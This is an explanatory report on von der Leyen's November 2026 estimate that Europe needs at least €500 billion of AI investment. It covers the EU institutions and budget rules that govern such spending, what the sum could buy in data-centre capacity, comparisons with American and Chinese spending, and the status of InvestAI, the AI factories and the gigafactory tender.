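# Ursula von der Leyen's call for €500 billion of AI investment and the plan to finance Europe's technological sovereignty

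## What did von der Leyen announce in Dublin, and who can decide on the money?

On 13 November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told reporters in Dublin that Europe needs at least €500 billion of investment in artificial intelligence (AI). She was speaking after an informal meeting of the leaders of the European Union's 27 member states. She said the money should come from private investors and from the EU's next long-term budget, which covers 2028 to 2034 and is officially called the multiannual financial framework. She also promised the leaders a proposal for financing technological sovereignty, the ability to use and develop key technologies without a foreign government or company being able to cut off access.

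The €500 billion is the Commission's estimate of how much investment is needed, and no EU institution has adopted it as a funding target. Two weeks after Dublin, EU leaders failed to agree on the long-term budget that would supply the public part. In late November, press reports described a fund of up to about €50 billion that would buy stakes in European AI and quantum companies. Whether any of this turns into spending depends on investors, who decide for themselves, and on institutions that von der Leyen does not control.

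### The Dublin meeting

Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, hosted the EU leaders at the Convention Centre Dublin, and António Costa, the president of the European Council, chaired the meeting (EconoTimes, *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin*, 2026). Ireland had taken over the EU's rotating six-month presidency on 1 July (The Irish Times, *'Ready to give our all'*, 2026). The day before the EU meeting, about 50 European leaders had met in the same building for a summit of the European Political Community, which includes countries outside the EU.

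Several news outlets called the Friday meeting the EU's first AI summit. It was the first meeting that the 27 heads of state or government had set aside for AI, but the EU had already passed its main AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, and the Commission had launched an AI investment initiative in February 2025. Ireland had also hosted an International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October. Costa sent the invitation, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026* (2026), on 3 November. He wrote that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed", a line that Stanciuc quotes in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (2026). On X, Costa gave the aims as competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and international cooperation on AI governance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026).

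The European Council's page for the event, *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026), lists two subjects, AI and support for Ukraine. On the morning of the meeting, Euronews, in *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders' first AI summit* (2026), expected a dispute over who should speak for Europe in peace talks to dominate. The leaders settled on a negotiating team that afternoon, which was the day's one clear agreement. They had less time for a first discussion of AI than Costa had planned.

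Two guests spoke to the leaders about AI, and their backgrounds matched the two halves of the agenda, industry and risk. Arthur Mensch is the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops its own AI models and is the largest AI company in Europe. He was not a neutral adviser on industry, since Mistral would be an obvious candidate for any European money spent on models or computing. Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher, won the Nobel Prize in physics for work that underlies modern AI systems and now warns of the technology's dangers.

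The leaders also had a steering note, a short paper that frames the questions for discussion. According to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center of Sovereignty Push* (2026), the note listed computing power, advanced models, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and software as things Europe gets from outside providers. European investors, according to the note, had not yet matched some of the large, high-risk investments that AI companies need, and capital from outside the EU often filled the gap. Von der Leyen's statement after the meeting dealt with Europe's dependence on both foreign technology and foreign capital.

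### The press statement, point by point

Von der Leyen and Costa held a joint press conference. The most detailed press account is *AB yapay zekada teknolojik bağımsızlığın yolunu arıyor*, from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı. It is in Turkish, so any English wording from it is a translation.

She began by describing AI as this generation's technological turning point. She then listed Europe's strengths, which were world-class industrial companies, a long manufacturing tradition, scientific expertise and a large stock of valuable industrial data, and argued that Europe had to turn them into global leadership. Her priorities were fast, wide adoption of AI, stronger technological capacity and sovereignty, and clear rules that create trust.

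She said that on average 37% of businesses in the EU use AI. The Commission wants to bring the technology "from the screen into the real world", as Anadolu quotes her, and to concentrate on the sectors where it can add the most value. She said the Commission would publish a first set of concrete steps within two weeks.

Most of the statement concerned capacity, starting with compute, the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Researchers and start-ups can already use public supercomputers through 19 AI factories, which are EU-supported centres across Europe. AI gigafactories would be much larger computing sites, funded jointly by public and private money. Von der Leyen said seven were being planned and that the Commission could "mobilise" around €30 billion for them. In EU usage, "mobilise" covers all the spending that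 a public contribution is supposed to bring about, most of it from other sources, so the Commission does not itself have the €30 billion. The gigafactory plan was also running late. On the morning of the meeting, Stanciuc described it as held up by a dispute between member states over competitiveness spending in the next long-term budget.

Von der Leyen also said that more compute was the key to developing European AI models. She said the Commission estimated that the goals she had described would require at least €500 billion of investment.

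News agencies and papers did not agree on what the €500 billion was for:

- Anadolu quotes her as tying the sum to the AI goals she had just set out, and its opening sentence links the money to Europe's technological independence in AI.
- The Chinese state agency, in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), relates the same "at least 500 billion" to Europe's "broader technological sovereignty ambitions", which could take in more than AI.
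- The Austrian agency APA, whose report appeared in Trend's *Von der Leyen* (2026), gives €500 billion without "at least", for purposes such as more compute and Europe's own frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.
- A photo caption in the Danish tabloid B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026) has her wanting the whole €500 billion for compute.

The Danish reading, that the figure covers compute alone, is probably too narrow. In Anadolu's account the figure comes directly after the passage on computing capacity, which would explain that reading, but the sentence containing it refers to the AI goals in general. It is harder to settle whether the figure covers only AI, as in Anadolu's version, or technological sovereignty as a whole, as in Xinhua's. The difference matters because technological sovereignty could also include quantum computing or telecoms.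 APA's "such as" is compatible with either version. The safest statement is that von der Leyen, in a speech about AI, gave an estimate of at least €500 billion for needs that include compute and frontier models.

The accounts by Anadolu, Xinhua and APA also all omit the period over which the €500 billion would be invested. Investing that much would be a far greater effort over three years than over ten, so without a period it is hard to judge the figure or to hold anyone to it later. The accounts also leave unclear whether the total includes the €30 billion for gigafactories, which would make up 6% of it.

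APA reports that the money would come from private investment and the EU's new long-term budget. Anadolu's longer account includes von der Leyen's reasoning. She said Europe has a lively start-up scene, but many companies cannot find the support they need to grow, which is why the Commission had set up the Scaleup Europe Fund. Large investments in chips, compute and frontier models were still missing, she said. To close the gap, Europe had to attract private investment and complete the Savings and Investments Union, the EU's programme for joining up national capital markets so that more savings reach companies. The next long-term budget had to reflect the same goal. Neither account gives the share that each source would carry or mentions national budgets, although member states also spend on AI themselves.

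Von der Leyen closed by saying she had seen a common will among the leaders to finance technological sovereignty, and she promised to bring an ambitious proposal to the next meeting. The common will is her own reading of the discussion. EconoTimes noted that the leaders' account of the meeting did not specify how governments and private investors would divide the cost.

### What Costa and Macron added

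Costa supported the call for more money but gave no figure. He said Europe needed significant additional funding to catch up with its global competitors and had to mobilise public and private investment to develop competitive models of its own. He was more specific than von der Leyen about which part of the EU budget might provide the money. He expected the next long-term budget to play a decisive role, in particular the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission has proposed within that budget to support industry and technology, including AI. EconoTimes reported him as saying that Europe could be "a leading and sovereign player" in certain key areas of the AI value chain. That goal is a little more limited than independence, because Europe would still buy a good deal from abroad.

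He gave more time than von der Leyen to her third priority, rules and trust. He considered clear oversight of AI's risks a precondition for public confidence and said, "Without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed." He wanted the EU to use its experience in regulating AI to shape global standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and he asked for an assessment of what AI will do to the labour market and to Europe's social model. Trust also affects the financing, because if citizens distrust the technology, their governments will find it harder to defend large subsidies for it, and businesses may be slower to buy what the subsidised companies produce.

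The French president, Emmanuel Macron, raised the idea of buying from European companies, which neither of the two had stressed. Writing on X after the meeting, he argued that if Europe wants its companies to grow at home, it should also give them their first large orders there, APA reported. According to Xinhua, he called for European AI companies to find computing power, capital and customers within Europe. Such purchasing needs no new line in the EU budget, because it redirects money that governments and companies already spend. Buyers can still lose out if the European product is more expensive or less capable than the foreign one.

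### Who does what in the EU

Four institutions matter for the money, and two of them have almost the same name.

The European Commission, headed by von der Leyen, is the EU's executive and has 27 members, one from each member state. It has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. It also manages most of the EU budget, but others must approve the money first.

The European Council consists of the heads of state or government of the member states, its own president (Costa) and the president of the Commission (von der Leyen). It sets the EU's political direction, but the Treaty on European Union expressly bars it from legislating. Costa and von der Leyen do not vote in the European Council.

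The Council of the European Union, usually called "the Council", consists of ministers from the national governments. Finance ministers meet as the Council on some days, and industry ministers on others. The Council adopts laws and budgets, in most cases jointly with the European Parliament.

The European Parliament has 720 directly elected members. It can amend most laws and the annual budget. Formally, it can only approve or reject the long-term budget, though the threat of rejection gives it a say in the negotiations beforehand.

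The leaders in Dublin could not have adopted the €500 billion even if all of them had wanted to, because the European Council does not make law and this was not even one of its formal meetings. The Irish presidency's page, *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, describes the purpose of the informal format as "open political discussion and strategic reflection". A formal European Council normally ends in written conclusions that all the leaders have accepted. Those of March 2026, for example, contain the measures of an economic agenda called "One Europe, One Market", which the leaders endorsed that day, according to *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference* (2026). An informal meeting tends to produce a less formal record. The one in January 2026 produced only *Oral conclusions drawn by President António Costa following the informal meeting* (2026), in which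 he spoke about relations with the United States and about Greenland.

Informal summits do sometimes produce agreed texts. In Budapest in November 2024, the leaders adopted a declaration on a "European Competitiveness Deal", according to IEU Monitoring. Such a text, like the conclusions of a formal meeting, is a political commitment. It can put pressure on the Commission to propose something and on ministers to accept it, but it does not create a budget line or oblige anyone to pay.

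### How a proposal becomes spending

"Proposal" here can mean a plan that von der Leyen presents to the leaders, in a paper or a speech, to gauge their support. It can also mean a legislative proposal, a legal text that the Commission adopts as a body and sends to the Council and the Parliament. Only a legislative proposal starts the procedure that can lead to spending.

Under Article 312 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, made up of national ministers, must adopt the long-term budget regulation unanimously, after the Parliament consents by a majority of all its members. The regulation caps how much the EU may commit each year, in total and under each broad heading. In practice, the heads of government negotiate the figures in the European Council, where a single leader can hold up the whole package, and the Council then writes their agreement into law. The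 European Council can allow the Council to adopt the regulation by qualified majority instead, but only by a unanimous decision.

Besides a budget ceiling, the European Competitiveness Fund needs its own regulation setting out what it may finance and on what terms. The Council can approve this regulation by qualified majority, which takes at least 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the EU's population, and the Parliament has full powers to amend it. One government can therefore block the size of the budget, but it takes a group of governments to block the fund's rules.

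If EU leaders wanted to pay for AI with a new source of EU income, such as a levy, the Council would have to approve it unanimously and every member state would have to ratify the decision under its own constitution.

The Council and the Parliament then agree the annual budget within the ceilings. They reached a deal on the 2026 budget on 15 November 2025, and the Council later formally adopted it, according to the Council of the EU's *Press releases and statements*. Only after this can the Commission, or a body acting for it, invite applications, choose projects and sign contracts. Payments follow as the work proceeds, often years later.

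Even if every vote goes smoothly, the public money in von der Leyen's plan cannot flow before 1 January 2028, when the next long-term EU budget starts. That is a long wait for a technology in which a model can fall behind within months. Until then, public spending on AI has to come out of the current EU budget or national ones.

The other source she named is private capital, which even an agreement among all 27 EU leaders could not commit. The EU can change the rules of its capital markets, take on part of the risk with guarantees, or invest alongside private funds. Pension funds, banks and technology companies still decide for themselves whether a European data centre or model developer is worth the money.

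### The meetings after Dublin

Taken literally, von der Leyen's "next meeting" was the formal European Council of 26 and 27 November, which gave her two weeks. But neither Anadolu nor Xinhua reports a date for the proposal, and Costa scheduled the leaders' next discussion of AI for 5 February 2027, at Alden Biesen, a castle in eastern Belgium. If she meant that discussion, she had nearly three months.

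Other meetings fell in between, but none had power over the EU budget. The Commission had scheduled an Apply AI Summit, on the use of the technology, in Brussels for 17 November. Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had invited European technology leaders to a meeting called "Tech Creators" in Paris on 2 December. AI's effects on society are to be a central theme of a Social Summit later in 2027.

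## What is the €500 billion meant to buy, and how does it compare with spending elsewhere?

At 2025 prices, €500 billion could build roughly ten gigawatts of AI data centres, several times what Europe has now. Four American companies expected to invest more than €500 billion in total in 2026 alone. Von der Leyen probably did not mean the whole sum for data centres, and press accounts of her estimate give neither a method nor a period, so any calculation has to assume what the money is for and when it would be spent.

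### Compute, models or a wider programme

*Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the narrowest account, tying the entire sum to computing capacity. The B.T. article, which comes from the Danish news agency Ritzau, also suggests that the money is for compute, and it is better evidence than its photo caption because it quotes von der Leyen directly. Ritzau first paraphrases her as saying that European start-ups need an enormous investment in compute to build advanced AI models. It then quotes her as saying that this would take massive investment, "at least 500 billion euros", by the Commission's own estimates. Later in the article, she says that Europe now lacks big investments in microchips and compute.

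In Ritzau's version, the €500 billion pays for compute, while in Anadolu's it pays for the AI goals in general. Both agencies translated and shortened her remarks, and either may have changed what the figure refers to.

APA's description of the investment, published by trend.at in *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), also includes frontier models. 张 and 赵 (2026), writing for Xinhua's Chinese-language service, go further in *欧盟领导人讨论人工智能与乌克兰和谈*. They report that the Commission put the cost of European technological autonomy at €500 billion or more, and that Europe still lacks large investments in chips, compute and frontier AI.

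The broadest list of what the money would buy appeared 17 days after the Dublin meeting, in NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). It reported von der Leyen as saying that the €500 billion would include mining the rare minerals that chips require, building computing technology and supplying a great deal of energy. The article gives no date or place for that statement. She may have expanded the list in a later speech, or the writer may have summarised several speeches. The headline is also an overstatement, since the EU has not launched a €500 billion programme.

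The agency reports best support the reading that the €500 billion is meant for chips, compute and frontier models. Anadolu and Xinhua's Chinese service both report that she named those three as the missing investments, and APA's shorter list fits within them. Only one source mentions minerals and energy, although data centres on this scale would need an energy supply. All of these reports are journalists' selections from what she said, so only an official transcript could settle the exact scope.

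Her inclusion of frontier models is a little surprising. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* that two months earlier, in her annual address, she told the European Parliament that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. They call this a major shift from 2025. Either she partly reversed that shift in Dublin, or she wants European models that are good enough to rely on without being the best in the world. The second aim would cost much less, so the choice affects how much of the €500 billion would go to models.

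"Technological sovereignty" does not refer to a fixed set of technologies either. The package that the Commission presented under that name in June 2026 covered semiconductors, AI, cloud services and open-source software, according to Europalov's *EU-strategi om europeisk teknologisuverenitet* (2026). If von der Leyen had the same list in mind, the €500 billion would have to cover cloud services and chip factories as well as AI. Chips alone could cost a great deal. In November 2026 the Commission committed €525 million to a European platform for chip design, including €440 million for grants to start-ups, EconoTimes reported. That is about 0.1% of €500 billion, and it pays only for designing chips, which is far cheaper than making them.

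### What is known about the estimate

APA calls the Commission's estimates new. Ritzau and Xinhua name no study, department or calculation behind them, and none of these accounts cites a published method.

There are two common ways to calculate such a figure, and its meaning depends on which was used. The Commission could have added up the cost of the data centres, chip plants and models that Europe needs, and that estimate could turn out too high if chips became cheaper. Or it could have calculated what Europe would have to spend to match the American or Chinese effort relative to the size of its economy. That estimate would rise whenever the Americans spent more, whether or not Europe needed the extra capacity. "At least" also makes the figure harder to interpret, because it sets no upper limit.

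The split between public and private money is nearly as vague. NewsIreland.EU reports von der Leyen as saying that most of the money would come from the private sector, without a percentage. When she launched InvestAI, the EU's initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI, she said the EU would contribute €50 billion, or a quarter (Fortune, 2025). *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission is offering €10 billion for the gigafactories and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors, which would make the public share a third. At those proportions, €500 billion would include between €125 billion and €167 billion of public money, but von der Leyen has not said that either would apply.

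The same money could also be counted twice. The European Commission (2025) presented InvestAI as a way to finance AI in Europe, including computing infrastructure, which is much the same purpose as the €500 billion. If the €500 billion includes InvestAI's €200 billion, the new need is €300 billion. The total may also include data centres that private companies would have built in Europe anyway. Including them makes the total easier to reach, but it then adds less to what Europe would have had without any plan.

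### The target of 15% of the world's AI compute

NewsIreland.EU also reports that the EU has set a target of tripling Europe's share of global AI compute to 15% by 2030. It does not name the document or official behind the target, so the target's legal and political status is unknown. The target may come from the June package, which dealt with AI and cloud capacity, or from the September address, in which von der Leyen announced plans to expand computing capacity, but neither link is confirmed. The Ritzau and Xinhua reports on the Dublin press conference do not mention the target, so there is no basis for saying that the Commission calculated the €500 billion to reach it.

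If tripling Europe's share of the world's AI compute would bring it to 15%, that share is now about 5%. Because the target is a share, the amount of compute Europe needs to reach it depends on how much everyone else builds. If Europe and the rest of the world both doubled their capacity, Europe would still have about 5%.

Several terms are also undefined. "Europe" might mean the EU or the whole continent, including Britain and Norway. "Compute" might be measured by the number of chips, the calculations they can perform or the electricity they draw. It is also unclear whether a data centre in Ireland owned by an American company would count as European. If so, Europe could reach 15% while becoming more dependent on foreign companies.

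### How many gigawatts would €500 billion buy?

Data centre builders measure the size of a site by the electricity it can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion. About $35 billion of that would go to Nvidia for chips and related equipment, and the rest to buildings, power supply, cooling and other hardware. Huang has a commercial interest in large projects, but buyers have planned for similar costs. OpenAI and its partners priced their Stargate project in the United States at $500 billion for ten gigawatts. Both figures date from 2025, and Huang has said that the amount going to Nvidia grows with each generation of chips, so the cost in late 2026 may well be higher.

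At $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, €500 billion would buy between 9.2 and 11.4 gigawatts. The low estimate uses the higher cost and Xinhua's November conversion of the sum to $551 billion. The high estimate uses the lower cost and the exchange rate McNeil used in July, which gives $570 billion. Middle values of $560 billion and $55 billion per gigawatt give 10.2 gigawatts.

That assumes every euro goes into data centres. If half went to chip factories, models, minerals or power stations, Europe would get about five gigawatts. The calculation also leaves out running costs. Ten gigawatts of data centres running constantly would use about 88 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Belgium does. At an illustrative price of €100 per megawatt-hour, that would cost almost €9 billion a year. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China,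 according to a Commission report that McNeil cites.

Ten gigawatts would be a large addition to Europe's AI data centre capacity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated the world's capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If Europe has 5% of that, a share NewsIreland.EU reports without a source, it has roughly 1.5 gigawatts. The whole €500 billion would then multiply its capacity nearly eightfold.

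The EU's public AI centres account for only part of this capacity. McNeil reports that the seven gigafactories, with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, would more than double the computing power of the existing network of 19 centres. If all the chips were equally powerful, the existing network would have fewer than 700,000. An advanced chip draws about two kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so 700,000 would need 1.4 gigawatts. The network's actual power draw must be well below that, because JUPITER in Germany, Europe's most powerful supercomputer, has only about 24,000 such chips.

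The gigafactory plan implies a much lower price. Spending €30 billion on 700,000 chips works out to about €43,000 per chip, including buildings and power supply, or roughly €21 billion ($24 billion) per gigawatt. At that price, €500 billion would buy about 23 gigawatts, more than twice the result from Huang's figures. But $24 billion is less than Nvidia's share of the cost of a gigawatt alone. The companies that win the contracts might use cheaper chips, or build in stages and raise more money later. If they want the newest Nvidia equipment from the start, €30 billion probably will not pay for seven sites of the planned size. Ten gigawatts is therefore the more cautious estimate of what €500 billion could buy.

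### Spreading the money over four years or ten

A slower programme delivers capacity later and has to replace chips that wear out or become obsolete before it ends. Buildings and power connections last for decades, but the large American technology companies write off their servers over five or six years. Some critics of the industry think an AI chip's useful life is closer to three years, because each new generation does much more work with the same electricity.

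The table below uses the middle values from above, $560 billion in total and $55 billion per gigawatt, and assumes equal spending each year. When chips reach the end of their life, the programme first spends $35 billion per gigawatt to replace them and then spends the rest on new sites.

| Period | Life of chips | Spending per year | Capacity after 4 years | Capacity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
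| 4 years | 5 years | €125 billion | 10.2 GW | 10.2 GW |
| 4 years | 3 years | €125 billion | 8.6 GW | 8.6 GW |
| 10 years | No replacement | €50 billion | 4.1 GW | 10.2 GW |
| 10 years | 5 years | €50 billion | 4.1 GW | 6.9 GW |
| 10 years | 3 years | €50 billion | 3.4 GW | 4.6 GW |

If chips last five years, a ten-year programme adds about one gigawatt a year at first. From the sixth year, nearly two thirds of the annual budget goes to replacing old chips, and growth slows to less than 0.4 gigawatts a year. The final capacity is about a third lower than the simple division suggests. If chips last three years, it is less than half the figure from that division.

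The four-year programme looks much better in the table partly because most of its replacement costs fall outside the period. Replacing the chips in 10.2 gigawatts of capacity every five years would cost about €64 billion a year, half the annual spending during construction. That money would have to come from customers or another budget. A slow programme has the advantage of buying newer chips in its later years, so a gigawatt built in the tenth year can do far more computing than one built in the first. The table doesn't show that improvement because it measures only electricity.

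### Would it be enough for 15%?

If a four-year programme began in January 2027 and spent everything on data centres, Europe would have 11.7 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, made up of 10.2 from the programme and the 1.5 it has now. That would be 15% of the world's capacity if the world total were 78 gigawatts. Under a ten-year programme, Europe would have only about 5.6 gigawatts by then, which would be 15% of a world total of 37.

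The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity at the end of 2025. The four largest American investors would add about nine gigawatts in a year if they put three quarters of their planned 2026 spending into AI data centres, at $55 billion per gigawatt. Five years at that pace would bring the world total to about 75 gigawatts. This assumes those companies never increase their spending, and it excludes the capacity that OpenAI's partners, other cloud companies and China are building.

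Europe would almost certainly fall short of 15% in 2030 if the €500 billion were spread over ten years. It might come close if all the money went on compute within four years, but only if growth elsewhere slowed. A four-year timetable is also unrealistic for the public part of the money, which could not come from the next long-term budget before 2028. Europe could do somewhat better if the target measures computing power rather than electricity, since its equipment would be newer than the world average. Private companies may also build in Europe outside the programme.

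### American spending

Commentators most often compare the €500 billion with spending by the big American technology companies. Early in 2026, Amazon said it expected to spend about $200 billion that year on capital investments, which are lasting assets such as buildings and servers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft gave no figure for the calendar year, but it had spent $37.5 billion in the last three months of 2025, a rate of $150 billion a year.

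Together that makes $640 billion to $670 billion, or roughly €560 billion to €610 billion. These were forecasts from the beginning of the year. Companies often revise such forecasts during the year, and in 2025 they mostly raised them. The same four companies had invested about $410 billion in 2025.

The American totals cover one year, while von der Leyen's €500 billion covers an unstated number of years, so comparing them directly would overstate Europe's planned spending. Over four years, Europe would invest €125 billion annually, about a fifth of what the four companies planned for 2026. Over the seven years of the EU's next long-term budget, it would invest €71 billion annually, about an eighth, and over ten years €50 billion, less than a tenth. Even over ten years, the investment would be a noticeable effort for the EU's economy. Annual output is about €18 trillion to €19 trillion, so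 €125 billion is about 0.7% of it and €50 billion a little under 0.3%.

The two figures also cover different things. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and all four companies build outside the United States, including in Europe. The €500 billion may include salaries and research for frontier models, which do not count as capital spending. Counting only AI data centres would lower both figures, but nobody can say by how much for Europe without knowing what the Commission counted.

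The companies also pay for much of their investment out of profits from cloud services, advertising and online retail. Europe has no technology company with profits on that scale. The five largest cloud providers in the EU are all American, according to the Commission report that McNeil cites, so European customers already help finance American AI investment.

### Chinese spending

China's spending is harder to measure because companies, banks, local governments and state funds all invest and report it differently. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that China's capital spending on AI would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan that year (about $84 billion to $98 billion, or roughly €75 billion to €90 billion). More than half would come from the government. Von der Leyen's €500 billion would exceed this annual rate if Europe spent it within four years, come close to it over seven and fall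 below it over ten. The estimate is more than a year old, and Chinese spending has probably grown since.

Individual Chinese companies invest far less than the American giants. In February 2025 the internet group Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That averages less than $18 billion a year, compared with the $200 billion that Amazon expected to spend in 2026. Headlines that compare Alibaba's three-year plan with an American company's annual budget therefore understate the gap. Comparing Europe's €500 billion with a one-year figure similarly makes Europe's spending look relatively larger than it is.

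Money also buys different things in China. American export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to the best Nvidia chips, so they often have to use weaker ones and more of them. However, McNeil cites a 2025 US Federal Reserve assessment that found an enormous supply of power for data centres in China, while the United States attracted most of the world's private AI investment. Europe can still buy the best American chips, but it has less power available than China and less private capital than the United States.

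## What had the EU already pledged for AI, and how much has been delivered?

Most of the money in the EU's earlier pledges for AI and chips was to come from sources other than the EU itself. InvestAI, which von der Leyen launched in February 2025, aims to mobilise €200 billion. The gigafactory plan of July 2026 aims for €30 billion, which partly overlaps with the InvestAI total. The figure given for the 2023 Chips Act was €43 billion. In early December 2026, the AI factories were open to users, but no company had won a contract to build a gigafactory, and the EU had committed only about €1 billion to the seven gigafactories it wants.

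### InvestAI and its €200 billion

About €150 billion of the InvestAI total came from private pledges that companies and investors had announced the day before von der Leyen spoke. Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025) quoted her as saying that European funds would "top up" the pledges of more than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral AI. The group, which called itself the EU AI Champions Initiative, said that international investment firms had earmarked the €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years. An earmark does not oblige a firm to invest if it finds nothing attractive to buy, and the group did not separate new money from investments the firms would have made anyway.

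The remaining €50 billion was the public part, but the EU did not have that much unspent in its budget. The Commission said at the launch that the initial funding would come from existing programmes: Horizon Europe (which funds research), the Digital Europe Programme, and InvestEU (which guarantees investments against losses). Member states could add money from their regional development funds. The Digital Europe Programme has only about €8 billion for the seven years to 2027, and it also pays for cybersecurity and training. The €50 billion therefore probably includes loans and guarantees, counted at the value of the projects they support.

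The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) includes "a new European fund of €20 billion" for gigafactories in the total. When the Commission and the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, signed an agreement on gigafactories in late 2025, they used the vaguer term "facility" for the €20 billion, which would support up to five sites, according to Commersant's *European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group will support the development*. The day after the Dublin meeting, EconoTimes still described this facility as a proposal awaiting formal approval. By then the Commission was also using the €20 billion figure for the amount it hoped private investors would put into gigafactories.

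It is hard to tell how much of the €200 billion has been invested, because companies do not label their spending as part of InvestAI. For example, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI in September 2025. That could count towards the private pledges, but ASML might have invested without them. The largest identifiable public sum is the roughly €1 billion that the EU has set aside for gigafactories, about 2% of the promised €50 billion.

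### The AI factories

The AI factories are an older and much smaller scheme. An AI factory is usually an existing supercomputing centre with extra AI chips, data storage and staff who help companies use the machine. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, began accepting applications for AI factories in 2024. Several started on supercomputers it had bought before the scheme existed.

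EUbusiness reported that the first call offered close to €1 billion from the Digital Europe Programme and Horizon Europe, plus the same amount from member states. After a third round of selections in October 2025, the Commission put total EU and national investment at about €2.6 billion. That is small compared with the other pledges, but the EU and the host countries have assigned this money to named centres.

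The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *AI Factories* lists 19 factories in 16 countries, with two each in Germany, Poland and Spain. It also lists 13 "antennas", smaller offices linked to a factory in another country. The Irish antenna, for instance, works with factories in Luxembourg and France.

Start-ups and other small and medium-sized companies can apply to EuroHPC for free computing time and technical support. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of the time, and the host countries control the rest. Researchers apply through separate calls. Under the terms EuroHPC set in 2025, one track for companies allows up to 50,000 chip-hours, enough to run about 23 chips continuously for three months. That is useful for adapting an existing model to a company's own data. Another track takes larger requests, but its users still share the machines with many other projects. Developers of frontier models use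 tens of thousands of chips for months at a time.

The largest machines behind the first factories have roughly 55,000 advanced chips in total: about 24,000 in Germany's JUPITER, 14,000 in Italy's Leonardo, 12,000 in Finland's LUMI and 4,500 in Spain's MareNostrum 5. The Italian and Finnish chips are from older generations. The network's full total is higher because EuroHPC has added newer systems and ordered others. For comparison, the American company xAI had about 200,000 chips at a single site in Memphis in 2025.

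Delivery has been reasonably close to plan. When EuroHPC chose the first seven factories in December 2024, it expected to deploy them in 2025 and 2026, according to European Interest's *European institution selects seven consortia to establish AI factories in the EU*. The factories have been helping users since 2025, though some of the new supercomputers will arrive later. However, they cannot train frontier models. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the law behind the gigafactories, describes even the most advanced factories as suited to "mainly middle-range AI models".

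### Who would pay for the gigafactories

The Council adopted that regulation on 16 January 2026. It allows the EU to cover up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment. One or more participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution. The consortium of companies and other partners that builds and operates the site pays for everything else, including running costs.

The regulation lets the public side either help pay for the equipment or promise to buy computing time of the same value. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking chose to buy computing time. The builders must therefore raise the money themselves, knowing that the EU and national governments will be paying customers once the site works. EuroHPC told bidders in a non-binding briefing that public money would follow only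 after it had accepted a site's first stage. A year earlier, it had proposed grants of up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment. The public share has hardly changed, at 34% (17% from the EU and 17% from member states), but most of the money now arrives later. This better protects taxpayers against half-finished sites but means the builders have to borrow more.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026) opened the call for tenders on 30 July 2026. The call covers up to seven gigafactories in two groups, or lots, and each site would grow in two phases. The EU amounts below are the maximum for each site, and member states have to match them.

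| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum chips, phase one | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, phase two | €400 million | €800 million |

The funding limits come from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). The chip numbers for the larger sites come from Agence Europe. For the smaller sites, the first-phase minimum comes from the EuroHPC briefing and the final size from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

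If all seven sites went ahead with the maximum support, the EU would pay €1 billion in phase one and €4 billion in phase two. Matching money from member states would bring the public total to €10 billion. The Commission expects another €20 billion from private investors, which would make up the €30 billion that von der Leyen mentioned in Dublin. The EU can pay the first €1 billion, about 3% of that total, out of its current long-term budget, but the €4 billion depends on the next budget, which EU leaders have not agreed.

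The €30 billion figure may also be too low. The EU can pay at most 17% of the cost of computing equipment, so it would contribute its full €5 billion only if the equipment cost €29.4 billion. That would leave almost nothing for buildings and power supply, so either the project costs more than €30 billion or the EU pays less than €5 billion. According to Open Future, the Commission has estimated that each gigafactory needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion, which would be €28 billion to €35 billion for seven.

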